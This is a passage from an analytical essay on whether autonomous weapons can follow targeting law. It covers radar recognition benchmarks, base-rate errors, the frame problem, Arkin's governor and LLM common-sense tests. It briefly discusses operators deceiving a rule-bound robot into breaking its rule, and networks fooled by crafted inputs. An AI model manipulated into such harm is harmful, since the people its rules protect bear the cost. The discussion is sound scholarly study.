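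The ground around each vehicle evidently differed from type to type in ways the network could learn. Researchers had warned about this in 2004 and 2005, so near-perfect scores on MSTAR have been poor evidence of battlefield performance for two decades. The test is also narrow. *Towards a Large Language-Vision Question Answering Model for MSTAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2026) uses a version with only one physical vehicle of each type. The network learns the T-72 tank from 299 images of one tank, taken with the radar looking down at 17 degrees, and is tested on 274 images of the same tank at 15 degrees.

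Shaya repeated the experiment on ATRNet-STAR, a newer and larger dataset covering 40 types of civilian vehicle in five kinds of surroundings. The table shows the percentage of vehicles that the network named correctly.

| Test | Whole image | Vehicle removed | Vehicle only | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSTAR, military vehicles | 99.1 | 73.3 | 98.5 | 10 |
| ATRNet-STAR, familiar surroundings | 90.8 | 63.3 | 87.3 | 2.5 |
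| ATRNet-STAR, new surroundings | 22.8 | 6.9 | 30.8 | 2.5 |

The network in the last row was trained on vehicles in two simple settings and tested on vehicles in three cluttered ones. It did better on the test when the background was hidden, so the background was lowering its score. The 22.8 percent shows how far a score can fall when only the setting changes, but the vehicles were cars, buses and trucks, so it doesn't estimate how well a weapon would recognize tanks.

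Training on more radar data did not fix this. A network first trained on about 180,000 radar images relied on the background even more. It scored 79.2 percent on MSTAR with the vehicle removed, and only 16.8 percent in the new surroundings. Accuracy also fell when the viewing angle changed. On ATRNet-STAR, accuracy averaged 57 percent when the nearest training angle differed from the test angle by 15 degrees, and 26 percent when the difference was 45 degrees.

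The most worrying result for a weapon concerns vehicles missing from its reference library. Shaya gave a network images of 30 vehicle types at the test angle, but images of the other ten only from an angle 45 degrees away. The network named those ten correctly 9 percent of the time and mislabeled 89.5 percent of their images as one of the 30 types supplied at the test angle. It had no option to answer "unknown". Shaya calls such errors confident, although the reported results do not measure certainty. Shaya suggests sending the image to a human analyst whenever the library has no view of a candidate vehicle from a similar angle. The viewing angle is always available to the system, so it could apply this rule without identifying the vehicle.

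Engineers sometimes fill such gaps with simulated images. *Combining SAR Simulators to Train ATR Models with Synthetic Data* (2025) reports 80.58 percent accuracy with one simulator and 86.35 percent with another. The models misclassified 20.4 percent of the T-72 images as T-62s, tanks of similar size. Counting both as main battle tanks raised accuracy to 92.14 percent.

Some errors matter much less than others. A weapon that mistakes one enemy tank for another has still found a military objective, while one that mistakes a bus for a troop carrier may kill everyone on board. A single accuracy figure does not distinguish between these errors. A commander needs to know how often the system classifies something civilian as military, and a test made up almost entirely of military vehicles cannot show that.

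Vision-language models, which learn from images together with text, are trained on a much wider range of scenes. But Alblas, Liezenga and colleagues (2026) note in *Beyond Benchmarks* that military images are underrepresented in the training data. They use these models to check other classifiers by sorting a classifier's mistakes into groups that a person can describe. This could reveal a pattern that average accuracy would hide, such as "wrong whenever there is snow", but only if the test images include snow.

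### Look-alikes and disguise

*Engagement-Aware Agentic Pursuit-Evasion* (2026) tested three models that can interpret images in a simulated defence against drones. Each approaching object had a 70 percent chance of being hostile and a 15 percent chance each of being a bird or a civilian drone. Across 240 games, the models engaged at most one bird. They engaged civilian drones dozens of times or more, because these were also quadcopters and could closely resemble the hostile ones.

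Birds and drones have different outlines, so a model can learn to tell them apart. But two quadcopters of similar design may differ only in who is flying them and why. Better cameras help only if there is a visible difference, such as a marking or a load.

An opponent can also deliberately remove the visible difference between combatants and civilians. Klincewicz's militants try to pass for civilians, unlike Harnad's horses, which don't try to pass for donkeys. A weapon would need to see through the militants' disguise to recognize a suicide bomber. If it learns to do this by treating some ordinary feature of civilian life as suspicious, it will endanger everyone who shares that feature.

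Deception also makes a measured error rate a less reliable guide to how often the system will err in use. A rate of 5 percent is an average over the cases in a test. An opponent who discovers which cases the system gets wrong can produce more of them, and the rate in use may then be far higher. Testers should include deliberate deception in their trials, but they can include only the kinds they have thought of. People fall for disguises too, but a disguise that fools one soldier may not fool another, whereas every copy of the same program is likely to make the same mistake.

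### When few of the people are combatants

None of these tests measured how well a machine can tell combatants from civilians. Even a good classifier would face a statistical difficulty where most people are civilians.

Suppose that 2 percent of the people a weapon observes are combatants. Its classifier flags 95 percent of the combatants and wrongly flags 5 percent of everyone else. Out of 10,000 people, 200 are combatants and 9,800 are not. The classifier flags 190 of the combatants and 490 of the others, or 680 people altogether. The share of flagged people who really are combatants is

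*190 / (190 + 490) ≈ 0.28*

So 72 percent of the people flagged are not combatants, although the classifier classifies 95 percent of people correctly. Overall accuracy is a poor guide here, because a program that never flagged anyone would classify 98 percent correctly.

For 90 percent of flagged people to be combatants, while the system still catches 95 percent of the real ones, engineers would have to cut the rate of false flags from 5 percent to about 0.2 percent. Requiring a second sensor to agree could also help if it made its mistakes independently. With the same error rates, both sensors would flag about 180 combatants and 25 others, so 88 percent of the people flagged twice would be combatants. But sensors often make the same mistakes. A farmer carrying a rifle will look armed to both, and the Rangers in Afghanistan who fired on their own side had three sources that agreed.

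The same arithmetic applies to the certainty threshold in Arkin's governor. Suppose a classifier learned from examples of which half were combatants, and its certainty figures are correct for that mixture. Among people it labels "combatant" with certainty 0.95, 95 percent would be combatants if the mixture on the street were the same. If combatants are rarer there, and nothing else about the images has changed, the true share is lower:

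| Certainty reported | True share if 50% are combatants | If 20% are | If 2% are |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 90% | 69% | 16% |
| 0.95 | 95% | 83% | 28% |
| 0.99 | 99% | 96% | 67% |
| 0.998 | 99.8% | 99% | 91% |

On a street where 2 percent of people are combatants, a threshold of 0.9 would allow attacks on people who are five times more likely to be non-combatants than combatants. Whoever sets the threshold would have to raise it to about 0.998 to get the 90 percent probability of a combatant that they probably intended. The weapon would then miss more combatants, which an army may accept. It would also rely on the classifier to distinguish 0.99 from 0.998, and testers need a very large number of examples to check whether it can.

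The program could instead correct its certainty for the local share of combatants before comparing it with the threshold. This is the right calculation, but someone has to estimate the share, which may be 2 percent on market day and 50 percent an hour later, after the civilians have fled. With a threshold of 0.9, a person whom the classifier labels with certainty 0.95 becomes a target once the estimate rises above about 32 percent, even if nothing about the person has changed. An intelligence officer who overestimates the number of fighters in a district makes the weapon more likely to attack anyone there.

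### Facts that a sensor cannot show

Many targeting rules depend on what people intend, whom they are working for or what is happening out of sight, so even a classifier that identified every object correctly could not settle how they apply. Soldiers cannot see these things either, but they can infer them from evidence, which differs from rule to rule, and a machine might in principle do the same.

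Surrender is an act of communication, so the evidence includes what the person is trying to convey. The program would need to follow the person's movements over several seconds, because a single image of someone with raised arms is not enough. It would also need to recognise the signs of surrender the opposing force uses, and detect whether the person is still holding a weapon or moving towards one. Coelho Mollo and Millière describe grounding between speakers, who check that they mean the same thing by asking each other to repeat or rephrase. A soldier who is unsure can likewise shout an order and see how the person responds. A drone could do this only if it could give the order and had time to wait for the response. To surrender to a drone, the person also has to know that it is there.

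A wounded person may be unable to signal anything. The evidence would then be physical, such as an injury, a failure to react to nearby sounds or a long period without purposeful movement. But a sniper in hiding also lies still, so the program would need information about what happened earlier, such as whether the person fell after an explosion or crawled into position.

Direct participation in hostilities depends on what an act contributes to the fighting and on whose behalf the person is acting. To tell whether the weapons thief in the ICRC's example is stealing for profit or to help the enemy, someone would have to find out where the weapons go next, whom the thief has been in contact with or what the thief has done before. Much of that evidence comes from informants and intercepted messages, and some of it becomes available only after the act is over. Because a civilian can be attacked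 only while taking part, the program would also have to establish that the participation has begun and has not yet ended.

The present use of a building is a more ordinary kind of fact, such as whether troops are sleeping in a school. A program can recognize the school from overhead camera images, but to learn how it is being used, the program needs evidence about who is inside and what they are doing. Soldiers going in with equipment would be good evidence of military use. Showing that they have left is harder, because an observer must have watched every exit or looked inside. Where the law depends on a building's intended future use, the program needs evidence about the enemy's plans.

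Learning from examples is also harder for these facts than for vehicles. The makers of MSTAR knew which tank they had imaged, down to its serial number. For a person who may have been taking part in hostilities, the label in the training data would usually be an analyst's judgement, and in many cases nobody could find out afterwards whether it was right. A network trained on such labels learns to predict what analysts would say. If the analysts tended to label any man carrying a spade at night as a bomber, the network will too, and it would still score highly when tested against the same analysts' labels.

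In the dispute about grounding, Coelho Mollo and Millière hold that the function of a network's internal state depends on the network's learning history. If they are right, a network rewarded for agreeing with analysts may have acquired the function of matching the analysts' opinions instead of tracking who was fighting. Designers could reduce this risk by training only on cases that later investigation settled, but those cases may be unusual, since investigators look into some strikes much more thoroughly than others.

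The proportionality rule depends on the word "excessive", and people who agree on all the facts about a strike can still disagree about whether the harm would be excessive. More evidence would not settle that disagreement, because the word does not refer to a hidden fact. Millière and Buckner discuss the view that words such as "justice" get their meaning from their place among other concepts, without referring to any particular thing. If that is right, a model might learn much about how people use "excessive" from legal and military writing, without sensor data. To apply the word to a particular strike, it would still need facts such as who is in the building.

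### What better sensors and training can settle

Engineering could improve recognition the most. When targets look different from everything else nearby, engineers can collect images from more places and angles, test whether the network is responding to the target itself, and measure how often it flags civilians or civilian objects. This could produce reliable systems for recognizing tanks, radars and warships, at least against opponents who are not disguising them. In a crowd with few combatants, the required error rate is so low that progress on vehicles is little evidence that anyone can reach it.

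Sensors and training can only partly resolve the legal questions. Longer observation would help show whether a school is occupied or a soldier has put down a rifle, and training could improve inferences when someone can later establish the truth. But neither can reveal a motive that left no trace or determine how much harm is too much.

Coelho Mollo and Millière could agree with Floridi and colleagues about everything a network does and still disagree about whether its states have meaning. No sensor will settle this philosophical question of grounding. A military can leave it open, provided it can show that the weapon applies the label "combatant" based on the right features of the people in front of it.

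## Why following the rules seems to require solving both problems

Klincewicz's argument begins with Arkin's claim that robots could fight more lawfully than soldiers because stress and anger do not affect them. Klincewicz accepts that this would be a strong reason to use such robots, and even assumes that engineers will overcome today's technical limits. The objection concerns what the software would have to do. In numbered steps, it runs as follows:

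1. Before each attack, a weapon that follows targeting rules must work out whether the attack meets the conditions in those rules.
2. The answer can depend on facts drawn from a very large range of possibilities, which no designer has set out in advance.
3. The weapon can take these facts into account in time only if it can find the relevant ones without examining all the others. To do that, it must solve the relevance problem or approximate a solution.
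4. It can take facts into account at all only if it has internal states that stand for the features of the world those facts concern. To do that, it must solve the representation problem or approximate a solution.
5. Therefore, a weapon can follow targeting rules only if it solves or approximates both problems.

Klincewicz supports the step about finding relevant facts with a dilemma based on Dennett's robots. If a weapon examines every possible consequence of firing, it will sit idle, like R1D1 and R2D1. If it fires without examining them, it will act rashly, like R1, and harm civilians or break the rules in some other way. Klincewicz writes that human soldiers "at least know when to stop thinking".

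This leaves out a third option, in which the weapon checks a short list of facts that its designers chose. Such a weapon is never paralysed, but Klincewicz would presumably call it rash unless the list was very good. The argument therefore depends on whether anyone can write a good enough list in advance.

In a note, Klincewicz grants that philosophers dispute how to state the frame problem and whether it exists, and asks sceptics to treat the robot story as an illustration of the gap between software like Arkin's governor and people's common-sense knowledge. This claim is easier to defend, but it differs in kind from the claim that there is an obstacle in logic, which would stop every program of a certain type, whatever its designers did. A gap in knowledge can shrink, so this version of the argument has to be checked again whenever AI systems improve.

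### The convoy and the moved funeral

Klincewicz tests the argument on Arkin's simulated convoy mission. Klincewicz argues that the words "discriminated" and "identifiable" in Arkin's description hide the representation problem. The description also says that the governor "assesses" whether force is permissible and "determines" that an order to attack applies, and Klincewicz argues that these two verbs hide the frame problem.

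Klincewicz is right about the first pair of words, since the simulator supplied the labels. The second pair needs a different criticism, because when the governor "determines" that the order to engage convoys applies, it only checks whether some stored statements are true, so it has no large space of possibilities to search. The designers had already decided which statements the program would compute, and their choice works for the situations they had in mind.

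Changing one detail of Arkin's other scenario takes the governor outside those situations. In the original, the drone finds enemy soldiers at a funeral, and the governor blocks the attack because the cemetery counts as a cultural landmark. If the soldiers held the funeral in an open field a kilometre away, still inside the kill zone, the target would not be near a cultural landmark and the prohibition would not apply. The governor would then allow the strike if the mission orders required attacks on gatherings of soldiers and the program detected no civilians or buildings nearby.

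If everyone in the field is a fighter, attacking them may not break any rule. The law of war does not protect fighters just because they are burying someone, and an order about cemeteries, read literally, does not cover a field. One officer might still hold fire, reasoning that the order was meant to protect burials or to avoid enraging people in the district, while another might read it literally and attack.

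The law matters more if other people are there. Funerals attract relatives, neighbours and clergy, so anyone who recognizes the scene as a funeral has a reason to expect civilians among the men in the rows. The governor does not recognize the scene as a funeral, and if its perception software has labelled every man in the rows a combatant, its estimate of civilian casualties will be zero.

A designer could add a symbol such as `TargetAtFuneral`, but some component would then have to compute it from clues like a shrouded body, a fresh grave and a battle the day before. Doing that is the representation problem. The new symbol also would not help if the men were standing in rows to be counted by an allied patrol they had surrendered to an hour earlier. They would be prisoners, and attacking them would be plainly unlawful. The designer could add a symbol for prisoners too, and another for people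 queuing for food, but only after thinking of each case.

### Which facts could bear on each rule

Whether a list can be good enough depends partly on the rule. Distinction needs the fewest facts when uniformed armies fight with tanks and aircraft. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) calls this mostly a matter of object recognition. Heller (2023), in *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, agrees and adds that a soldier in enemy uniform is normally a lawful target whatever they are thinking. The weapon would still have to check for medics and chaplains, because the law protects them even though they also wear uniforms.

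The list grows when fighters wear ordinary clothes, because the weapon then has to judge what people are doing. The ICRC's guidance has three tests for direct participation in hostilities: threshold of harm, direct causation and belligerent nexus. Every Casualty's *Civilians participating in hostilities* explains that an act meets the first test if it is likely to harm a party's military operations or to harm protected people and property, and meets the second if it causes that harm in one step. Belligerent nexus means the act is designed to support one side against the other. According to Heller, the ICRC treats this as the objective purpose of the act, which does not depend on each participant's state of mind.

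That makes a machine's task easier in some cases. Heller's examples include firing at the enemy and delivering ammunition to soldiers at the front, both of which can be visible. But *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* concedes that other forms of participation, such as acting as a lookout or directing mortar fire by mobile phone, are hard to detect. Suppose a man is on a roof, talking on a phone, as a patrol passes. It matters whether mortar shells land soon after he speaks and whether he did the same thing yesterday, when there was no patrol. It also matters whether the roof is the only place in the village with a signal, which few designers would think to list among the facts that decide whether a man may be shot.

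In a proportionality judgment, the expected harm to civilians may depend on whether school has finished for the day or whether a warehouse contains chlorine. The military advantage may depend on whether the officer in the building lost his command last week or a ceasefire begins at midnight. Sometimes one fact matters far more than the rest. Heller points out that if the target is as valuable as Osama bin Laden was, only massive civilian harm would be excessive. If the target is a submerged submarine, there may be no civilians to consider.

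The duty to take precautions requires an attacker to consider alternatives to the planned attack, such as whether another aircraft has a smaller bomb, or whether the truck will leave town if the attacker waits twenty minutes. Someone can nearly always think of another alternative. The treaty requires only "feasible" precautions, so an attacker does not have to consider every alternative, but the treaty does not specify which ones an attacker may ignore.

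Hostile intent raises the greatest difficulty because it concerns what a person is about to do. Heller discusses an example from Human Rights Watch, which campaigns against these weapons. Two children are playing with toy guns near a soldier, and their frightened mother runs after them, shouting. An autonomous weapon might register two armed people and a third running towards it. Heller quotes Marcello Guarini and Paul Bello, who argue that such problems are especially serious among civilians. A robot that cannot tell fear from anger will struggle to judge what people intend, and without such judgements it cannot reliably tell threatening behaviour from harmless behaviour.

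Heller replies that critics exaggerate the role of intention. Whether the guns are toys is a question of object recognition, and if the mother shouts "put your toys down", the machine needs only to understand speech. But Heller concedes that if the guns look real and the mother says nothing that clear, a human would be better than a machine at recognizing that the children are playing.

This concession matters for rules of engagement. Heller's best examples come from the law of war, which often lets an attacker rely on outward signs such as a uniform or raised hands. An order that permits force against hostile intent requires predicting what someone will do. That prediction still relies on outward signs, but many different signs might matter, including a mother's expression and a child's laugh.

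### Rules written for people who can interpret them

The anthropologist Lucy Suchman (2016) gives a general reason why such lists stay incomplete. *Situational awareness and adherence to the principle of distinction*, her briefing paper for a United Nations meeting on these weapons, contrasts two meanings of "rule". In a conventional program, a rule specifies exactly which conditions lead to which action. A military rule leaves part of this open, because its writers expect trained people to judge how it applies in their situation. Suchman regards this vagueness as useful because it lets one order cover situations that nobody foresaw.

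For example, the treaty Additional Protocol I essentially defines a civilian as someone who is not a combatant, and Suchman points out that nobody can turn this definition into an algorithm for recognizing civilians. She concludes that machines will probably never be able to identify lawful human targets and that states should prohibit the weapons.

Her account of military rules is persuasive and supports Klincewicz's second step. Her conclusion also depends on the claim that designers must translate every rule into unambiguous conditions before a machine can act on it. That described most software reasonably well in 2016, but it does not fit language models, which can apply an order written in ordinary English to a case that nobody listed. Suchman objected in a note that machine learning systems still depend on data in specified formats. But a fixed format for text or images does little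 to limit what the text or images can be about. Whether language models interpret orders well is a separate question that has to be tested.

### One rule and a tower of soda cans

A designer might try to avoid these difficulties by giving the machine very simple rules. In *Machine Ethics, the Frame Problem, and Theory of Mind*, Briggs explores this idea with a thought experiment about a robot whose only rule is that it must not knock down a tower of soda cans that does not belong to its operator. The robot knows who owns each tower, and the red tower belongs to someone who is absent.

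The first robot refuses when the operator tells it to knock down the red tower. The operator then steers it in front of the tower and tells it to go straight, and it drives into the cans. Like R1, it has not derived a side effect of its action. The designers can add a rule about driving into towers, but the red tower might be hidden behind another one, or a neighbouring tower might fall on it.

After the designers fix this, the operator starts lying. The operator says that the robot's sensor is faulty and the red tower is really green, and a robot that accepts everything it is told knocks the tower down. An improved version gives its sensor readings priority over the operator's claims, so the operator says instead that the owner has given the tower away. The robot can't check this with a camera, and it knocks the tower down.

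The designers then build a robot that rejects anything an operator tells it after giving it a forbidden order. The dishonest operator can no longer fool it, but honest users complain. One user had forgotten which tower was which, and the robot rejected the correction. Briggs concludes that the robot has to work out what its operator knows and wants, so that it can tell a mistake from an attempt to misuse the robot.

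Briggs did not test a real robot, but the story is good support for the claim that relevant facts are hard to list, because this is true even with a simple rule and cans in plain view. Almost any fact can become relevant once someone is looking for a way around the rule. In a war, an informant with a grudge might report that a neighbour's house is an arms depot. A weapon's program might need information about a land dispute between the two to assess the report.

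The story also shows what caution costs. The most suspicious robot never breaks its rule, and its users consider it broken.

### Reasonable judgement instead of a complete search

Klincewicz's weapon becomes paralysed because it tries to examine every consequence of firing. The law of war requires no one to do this. Under the Rendulic Rule, which comes from the trial of German generals after the Second World War, courts judge commanders on the information reasonably available to them when they decided. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* illustrates this with wounded soldiers in a trench. The law expects an infantryman clearing the trench to recognize that someone is out of the fight, because he can see and hear it. It does not expect this of the pilot of a fast jet attacking the same trench, who usually cannot tell.

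American guidance takes a similar approach. The Lieber Institute's *2023 DoD Manual Revision* (2023), a set of commentaries on the Pentagon's law of war manual, notes that the 2015 text said customary law contains no presumption of civilian status. The 2023 text, as quoted by the Lieber Institute, tells commanders to presume that people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates they are military objectives. Another Lieber Institute commentary argues that attackers may still act despite some doubt. When it released the revision, the US Department of Defense stressed that the law lets commanders act quickly on a good-faith assessment of the information they have.

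A weapon can therefore stop searching long before it has considered everything, so it does not need a perfect solution to the frame problem. It still needs an approximate one, because a reasonable commander considers most of the facts that matter and ignores irrelevant ones. The legal standard presupposes this ability and sets how much of it courts should expect.

The standard is also difficult to apply to a machine because it depends on what information is "reasonably available". A networked drone may have access to years of surveillance video, intercepted calls and reports, far more than an infantryman could have. If a report that the men in the field are prisoners is on a server the drone can reach, but its program never looks for it, it is hard to argue that the information was unavailable. Giving a weapon more data can therefore raise the standard its users have to meet, and it also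 gives the program more to search.

The Rendulic Rule is a standard for judging people, so in practice a court would apply it to the commander who launched the weapon. The commander's information may be an hour old when the weapon fires. The court would then have to ask whether it was reasonable for the commander to rely on the program to handle everything that happened in that hour.

### Holding fire

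The treaty also weakens the dilemma by requiring the attacker to treat a person as a civilian if the weapon cannot settle whether they are one. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* notes that in wars where fighters wear no uniform, distinction often requires soldiers to withhold fire until someone commits a hostile act. A designer could have the weapon hold fire if it has not finished checking within a time limit. If it got stuck working through trivial consequences, as R1D1 did, it would then waste time without killing anyone.

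Klincewicz's conclusion is too strong if following the rules only means obeying prohibitions, because a weapon that never fires obeys them all without solving either problem. The argument also needs the premise that the weapon must attack a useful share of the lawful targets it meets. Klincewicz can fairly add this premise, because Arkin wants robots that replace soldiers, and an army has no use for a robot that never fires.

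Holding fire can also harm people. If a weapon guarding a platoon doesn't fire during an attack, soldiers may die, and the weapon may have failed to carry out an order to defend them. A missile already in flight has to come down somewhere, so its makers need to provide a safe way to abort. In most attacks that an army chooses to make, though, the army loses an opportunity by waiting, without any harm to civilians.

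The more serious limit is that a weapon will hold fire only if its program detects uncertainty. R1 pulled out the wagon without hesitating because nothing in its reasoning indicated a gap. Likewise, the governor at the moved funeral has a value for every statement it needs, and may correctly identify the men as enemy soldiers with 0.99 certainty. If they are prisoners, the error comes from a fact the program never considered, and a stricter certainty threshold will not reveal it. Holding fire therefore protects civilians from a weapon that cannot reach a decision, but not from one that reaches a decision without considering a relevant fact.

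A designer could make the weapon hold fire whenever a scene differs from the ones its testers approved. A hundred men standing in rows would probably be unusual enough to trigger this. But every scene differs in some way, because the light has changed or there is a goat on the road. If any difference counts, the weapon will almost never fire. If only important differences count, the program still needs a solution to the relevance problem to identify them.

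The safeguard could still help. Even a crude measure of how unusual a situation is might catch many of the cases that a list misses, though it would also cause many unnecessary refusals.

### Comparison with real soldiers

Klincewicz remarks that soldiers know when to stop thinking, but they sometimes stop too early. Heller argues that critics of autonomous weapons compare them with an idealized human who sees accurately, reasons well and keeps fear under control.

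Heller returns to the example of the children with toy guns but changes the soldier, who is now a terrified new recruit. He has not slept for 36 hours and recently saw a close friend die. There is fighting all around him, and the boys are fifteen. A soldier in this state may well mistake the mother's fear for anger, or fire by reflex, even though he has the ability to understand the scene.

Heller connects this to research on quick, intuitive thinking, which by one estimate accounts for almost 95 percent of human decisions. Intuitive thinking relies on rules of thumb, which save time but cause systematic errors. Samuels explains people's ability to find relevant facts in roughly the same way, by their use of such rules. The rules of thumb that keep a soldier from freezing like R2D1 can also lead him to shoot a child.

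This is a strong reply to anyone who would reject a weapon because it sometimes overlooks something, but it doesn't show that machines overlook less. Some of Heller's evidence for machine ability comes from far easier settings, such as a system that sorted photos of consumer products into a thousand categories with 94.78 percent accuracy. Clothes in a shop photo are clean and fully visible, and nobody is using them as a disguise. Another system recognizes certain types of weapon with nearly 95 percent certainty, but on a street where few people are armed, a 5 percent error rate could still make most alarms false.

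Heller is more convincing on deception. Fighters would hardly have kept pretending to be civilians for centuries if soldiers usually saw through it. A machine that failed to detect a false surrender might be no worse than a soldier, and since it has no life to protect, it could hold fire until the person reached for a weapon.

### How good an approximation must be

Klincewicz requires a weapon to solve the two problems "or approximately solve" them, but doesn't specify how close the approximation must be. Without a standard, the conclusion is hard to dispute, because any weapon that performs well can be said to have approximately solved them. One possible standard, based on the comparison with soldiers, is that the weapon should overlook decisive facts no more often than competent soldiers would in the same place, and still attack enough lawful targets to be worth using.

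Suppose a weapon meets 1,000 apparent targets, and its list of facts gives the right answer for 950 of them. In the other 50 cases, a fact that is not on the list should stop the attack. A program that checks only the list attacks all 1,000, and 50 of those attacks are wrong. Now add a safeguard that holds fire in 80 percent of the 50 cases but also, needlessly, in 20 percent of the 950. The program then makes 10 wrong attacks and 760 right ones, and misses 190 lawful targets. The share of its attacks that are wrong falls from 5 percent to

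*10 / (10 + 760) ≈ 1.3 percent*

If experienced soldiers in that place would have made five wrong attacks, the weapon is not yet good enough, even though the safeguard prevented most of the errors.

The simpler program, which checks only the list, might be good enough in a different place. For a weapon that attacks warships far from any shipping lane, an unlisted fact might matter in only one case in 1,000, so the program would make one wrong attack in those 1,000 cases. How good the approximation has to be therefore depends on where the weapon is used as well as on its software.

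Testers would struggle to measure these numbers. They can count how often the program misjudges a listed fact, but to count the other errors they need test scenes containing facts that the designers did not think of. Suchman describes a similar limit, drawing on the computer scientist David Parnas's criticism of American plans for missile defence in the 1980s. A simulation can show that software meets its specification, but it cannot guarantee that the specification fits the conditions of a real war. Suchman thinks only repeated trials in realistic conditions could do that, and considers such trials impossible for complex lethal weapons.

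That goes too far, because an army can run a weapon's software without letting it fire. It could fly the sensors over a conflict, record which attacks the program would have made, and have investigators find out later who the people were. Such trials would reveal some unlisted facts but, because people have little reason to deceive a weapon that never fires, fewer of the enemy's tricks.

### From complex software to hacking

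Klincewicz uses the argument about the two problems to reach a further conclusion, that armies should never deploy these weapons. Klincewicz predicts that no simple algorithm will solve the problems, so the software will be enormously complex, perhaps with separate search methods for hostage situations, dense forests and so on. More complex programs tend to have more bugs, and hackers can exploit some of those bugs to take control. A weapon that is better at following the rules would therefore be easier to hijack. Klincewicz repeats this reasoning in a later paper, *Autonomous weapon systems, asymmetrical warfare, and myths* (2018).

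One reply is that the 2015 paper explicitly sets machine learning aside. Language models got their breadth from training, not from a collection of search methods for different situations. Training stores what they learn as numerical weights, and the code that runs those weights can be fairly compact, so the number of bugs per line of code is a poor guide to the risk. The 2018 paper does include machine learning among the techniques such weapons would use, but its argument still relies on bugs in complex programs. Trained networks also have their own weaknesses, since an opponent may be able to design inputs that fool them.

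Another reply appeals to formal verification, which uses mathematical proof to show that a program meets a specification. This has traditionally been extremely slow. Verifying the core of one operating system, seL4, took 20 person-years. AI systems can now write machine-checkable proofs, which could make the work much faster. Such proofs can rule out memory errors, including the buffer overflow, Klincewicz's main example of an exploitable bug. In a buffer overflow, a program receives more data than it has reserved space for, and an attacker hides commands in the excess.

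Such proofs greatly weaken the claim that complex software must be easy to hack. But they do not cover stolen passwords or false reports, and proving that a program applies the word "combatant" correctly would require an exact specification of who counts as one.

The argument from hacking also depends less on autonomy than Klincewicz suggests. One of the paper's own examples is militants in Iraq intercepting the video feeds of Predator drones, which human pilots were flying. Klincewicz considers cutting off all communication with an autonomous weapon to keep hackers out, but then nobody could tell it after launch that the men in the field were prisoners.

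## How much common sense current AI systems have

Klincewicz claims, more modestly, that military software lacks the common-sense knowledge people have. Researchers can test this claim, and the results have changed a great deal since 2015.

Common-sense knowledge is the large body of everyday knowledge about people, objects and situations that humans use without being told to. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (Gevers and Daelemans, 2026) describes it as covering physical objects, events, social relations, beliefs, goals, emotions, norms and likely consequences. A soldier uses it to recognize that a truck piled high with mattresses is probably carrying a family away from the fighting, even though no targeting rule mentions mattresses.

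The best-known attempt to write this knowledge down was Cyc, a project that the computer scientist Douglas Lenat started in 1984. Lenat's staff entered everyday facts by hand in a logical language. The work went slowly because most facts had exceptions and depended on other facts that someone also had to enter. After three decades and millions of entries, the collection was still incomplete. In 2011 the computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed a test of common sense, the Winograd schemas. In "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big", the word "it" means the trophy, but if "big" becomes "small", it means the suitcase. The best program in a 2016 contest got about 58 percent of such questions right, not much better than guessing. By 2019 language models were getting about 90 percent right, although nobody had entered everyday facts for them by hand.

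### Everyday questions in text

Language models have now roughly caught up with people on a harder test of the same kind. SimpleBench has 213 multiple-choice questions with six options each. According to Epoch AI's *SimpleBench*, they include trick questions and situations that require an understanding of space, time or social cues. The test's own page, *Where Everyday Human Reasoning Still Surpasses Frontier Models*, reports an average score of 83.7 percent for people and a score of 81.9 percent for Anthropic's Claude Fable. Tabbit (2026), a secondary source, reports that the public leaderboard later listed Fable 5.1 at 86.6 percent.

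The human average comes from nine people who each answered 25 questions, 225 answers in all. With so few answers, it could easily be off by five percentage points in either direction, so neither model's score is clearly different from it. The gap Klincewicz described has therefore more or less closed on short written puzzles.

A model can still reason differently from people in ordinary situations. *Are Large Reasoning Models Good Everyday Reasoners?* (2026) tested models that work through a problem step by step before answering. They matched everyday reasoning nearly perfectly where it agrees with textbook logic, but much less well where the two diverge. The two can also diverge on military orders. A soldier who hears "you may fire if they fire at you" understands that he or she does not have permission otherwise, but in formal logic the sentence leaves open whether the soldier may fire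 in other cases.

It is also unclear how well scores on common-sense tests predict performance on other tasks. Gevers and Daelemans ranked 23 openly available models on four widely used tests, including one based on the Winograd schemas, and checked whether the same models did best on eight other tasks that require unstated knowledge. The scores best predicted how well a model keeps track of a character's false belief and follows the physical consequences of events in a story. They were poor predictors of how well it recognizes emotions or sarcasm. Most of the models were older and smaller, so the result is better evidence about the tests than about current systems. But it is a reason not to infer from a high common-sense score that a model could tell a frightened mother from an angry one.

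Tests of common sense also have faults. *The Periodic Table of LLM Reasoning* (2026) cites a review of 139 common-sense benchmarks that found wrong labels and narrow coverage. It also describes a study of one popular test in which models often chose the same answer even after researchers replaced the question with irrelevant text.

### Choosing among ten facts about a city

Oka (2025), in *Evaluating Large Language Models on the Frame and Symbol Grounding Problems*, tried to test the relevance problem directly. The prompt asks the model to act as a city guide and lists ten facts:

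1. The street has an old café.
2. A small car has broken down at the roadside.
3. Some children are playing in the square.
4. A distant building's windows have begun to flash.
5. It is sunny, but the forecast is for light rain in the afternoon.
6. A shopping mall is giving out ice cream.
7. An apartment building is in danger of collapsing.
8. Ambulances keep arriving at a large hospital and leaving again.
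9. Vehicle inspections are delaying the trains.
10. The mimosas in a park are in full bloom.

The model has to identify which facts affect a user's route to the library and which it can ignore, and then suggest a route. A follow-up adds that construction has closed the path near the café and that the user also wants to take a train to a museum afterwards. This is a clever addition because it makes the café and the train delays relevant, when they hardly mattered before.

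A second task, on symbol grounding, describes an imaginary object called a "kluben", which is warm, soft and elastic and absorbs light. The model must invent a story about it, imagine its emotions and explain how its properties are related.

Oka tested 12 models, one of them in two versions, with five trials for each of the 13 conditions. Each answer received up to 10 points on each of six criteria, for a maximum of 60. The frame task's criteria included selecting relevant information, adapting to new information and finding a good route. The table gives the average scores.

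| Model | Frame task | Grounding task |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT o3 | 53.6 | 56.6 |
| ChatGPT 4o | 47.0 | 53.4 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 44.6 | 54.2 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 41.0 | 48.4 |
| Phi 3 | 28.0 | 46.0 |
| Llama 3.2 3B Instruct | 27.8 | 50.2 |
| Phi 3, compressed | 19.0 | 41.0 |
| TinyLlama v0.2 | 10.0 | 9.0 |
| TinyLlama v1.0 | 10.0 | 6.0 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 5.4 | 10.4 |
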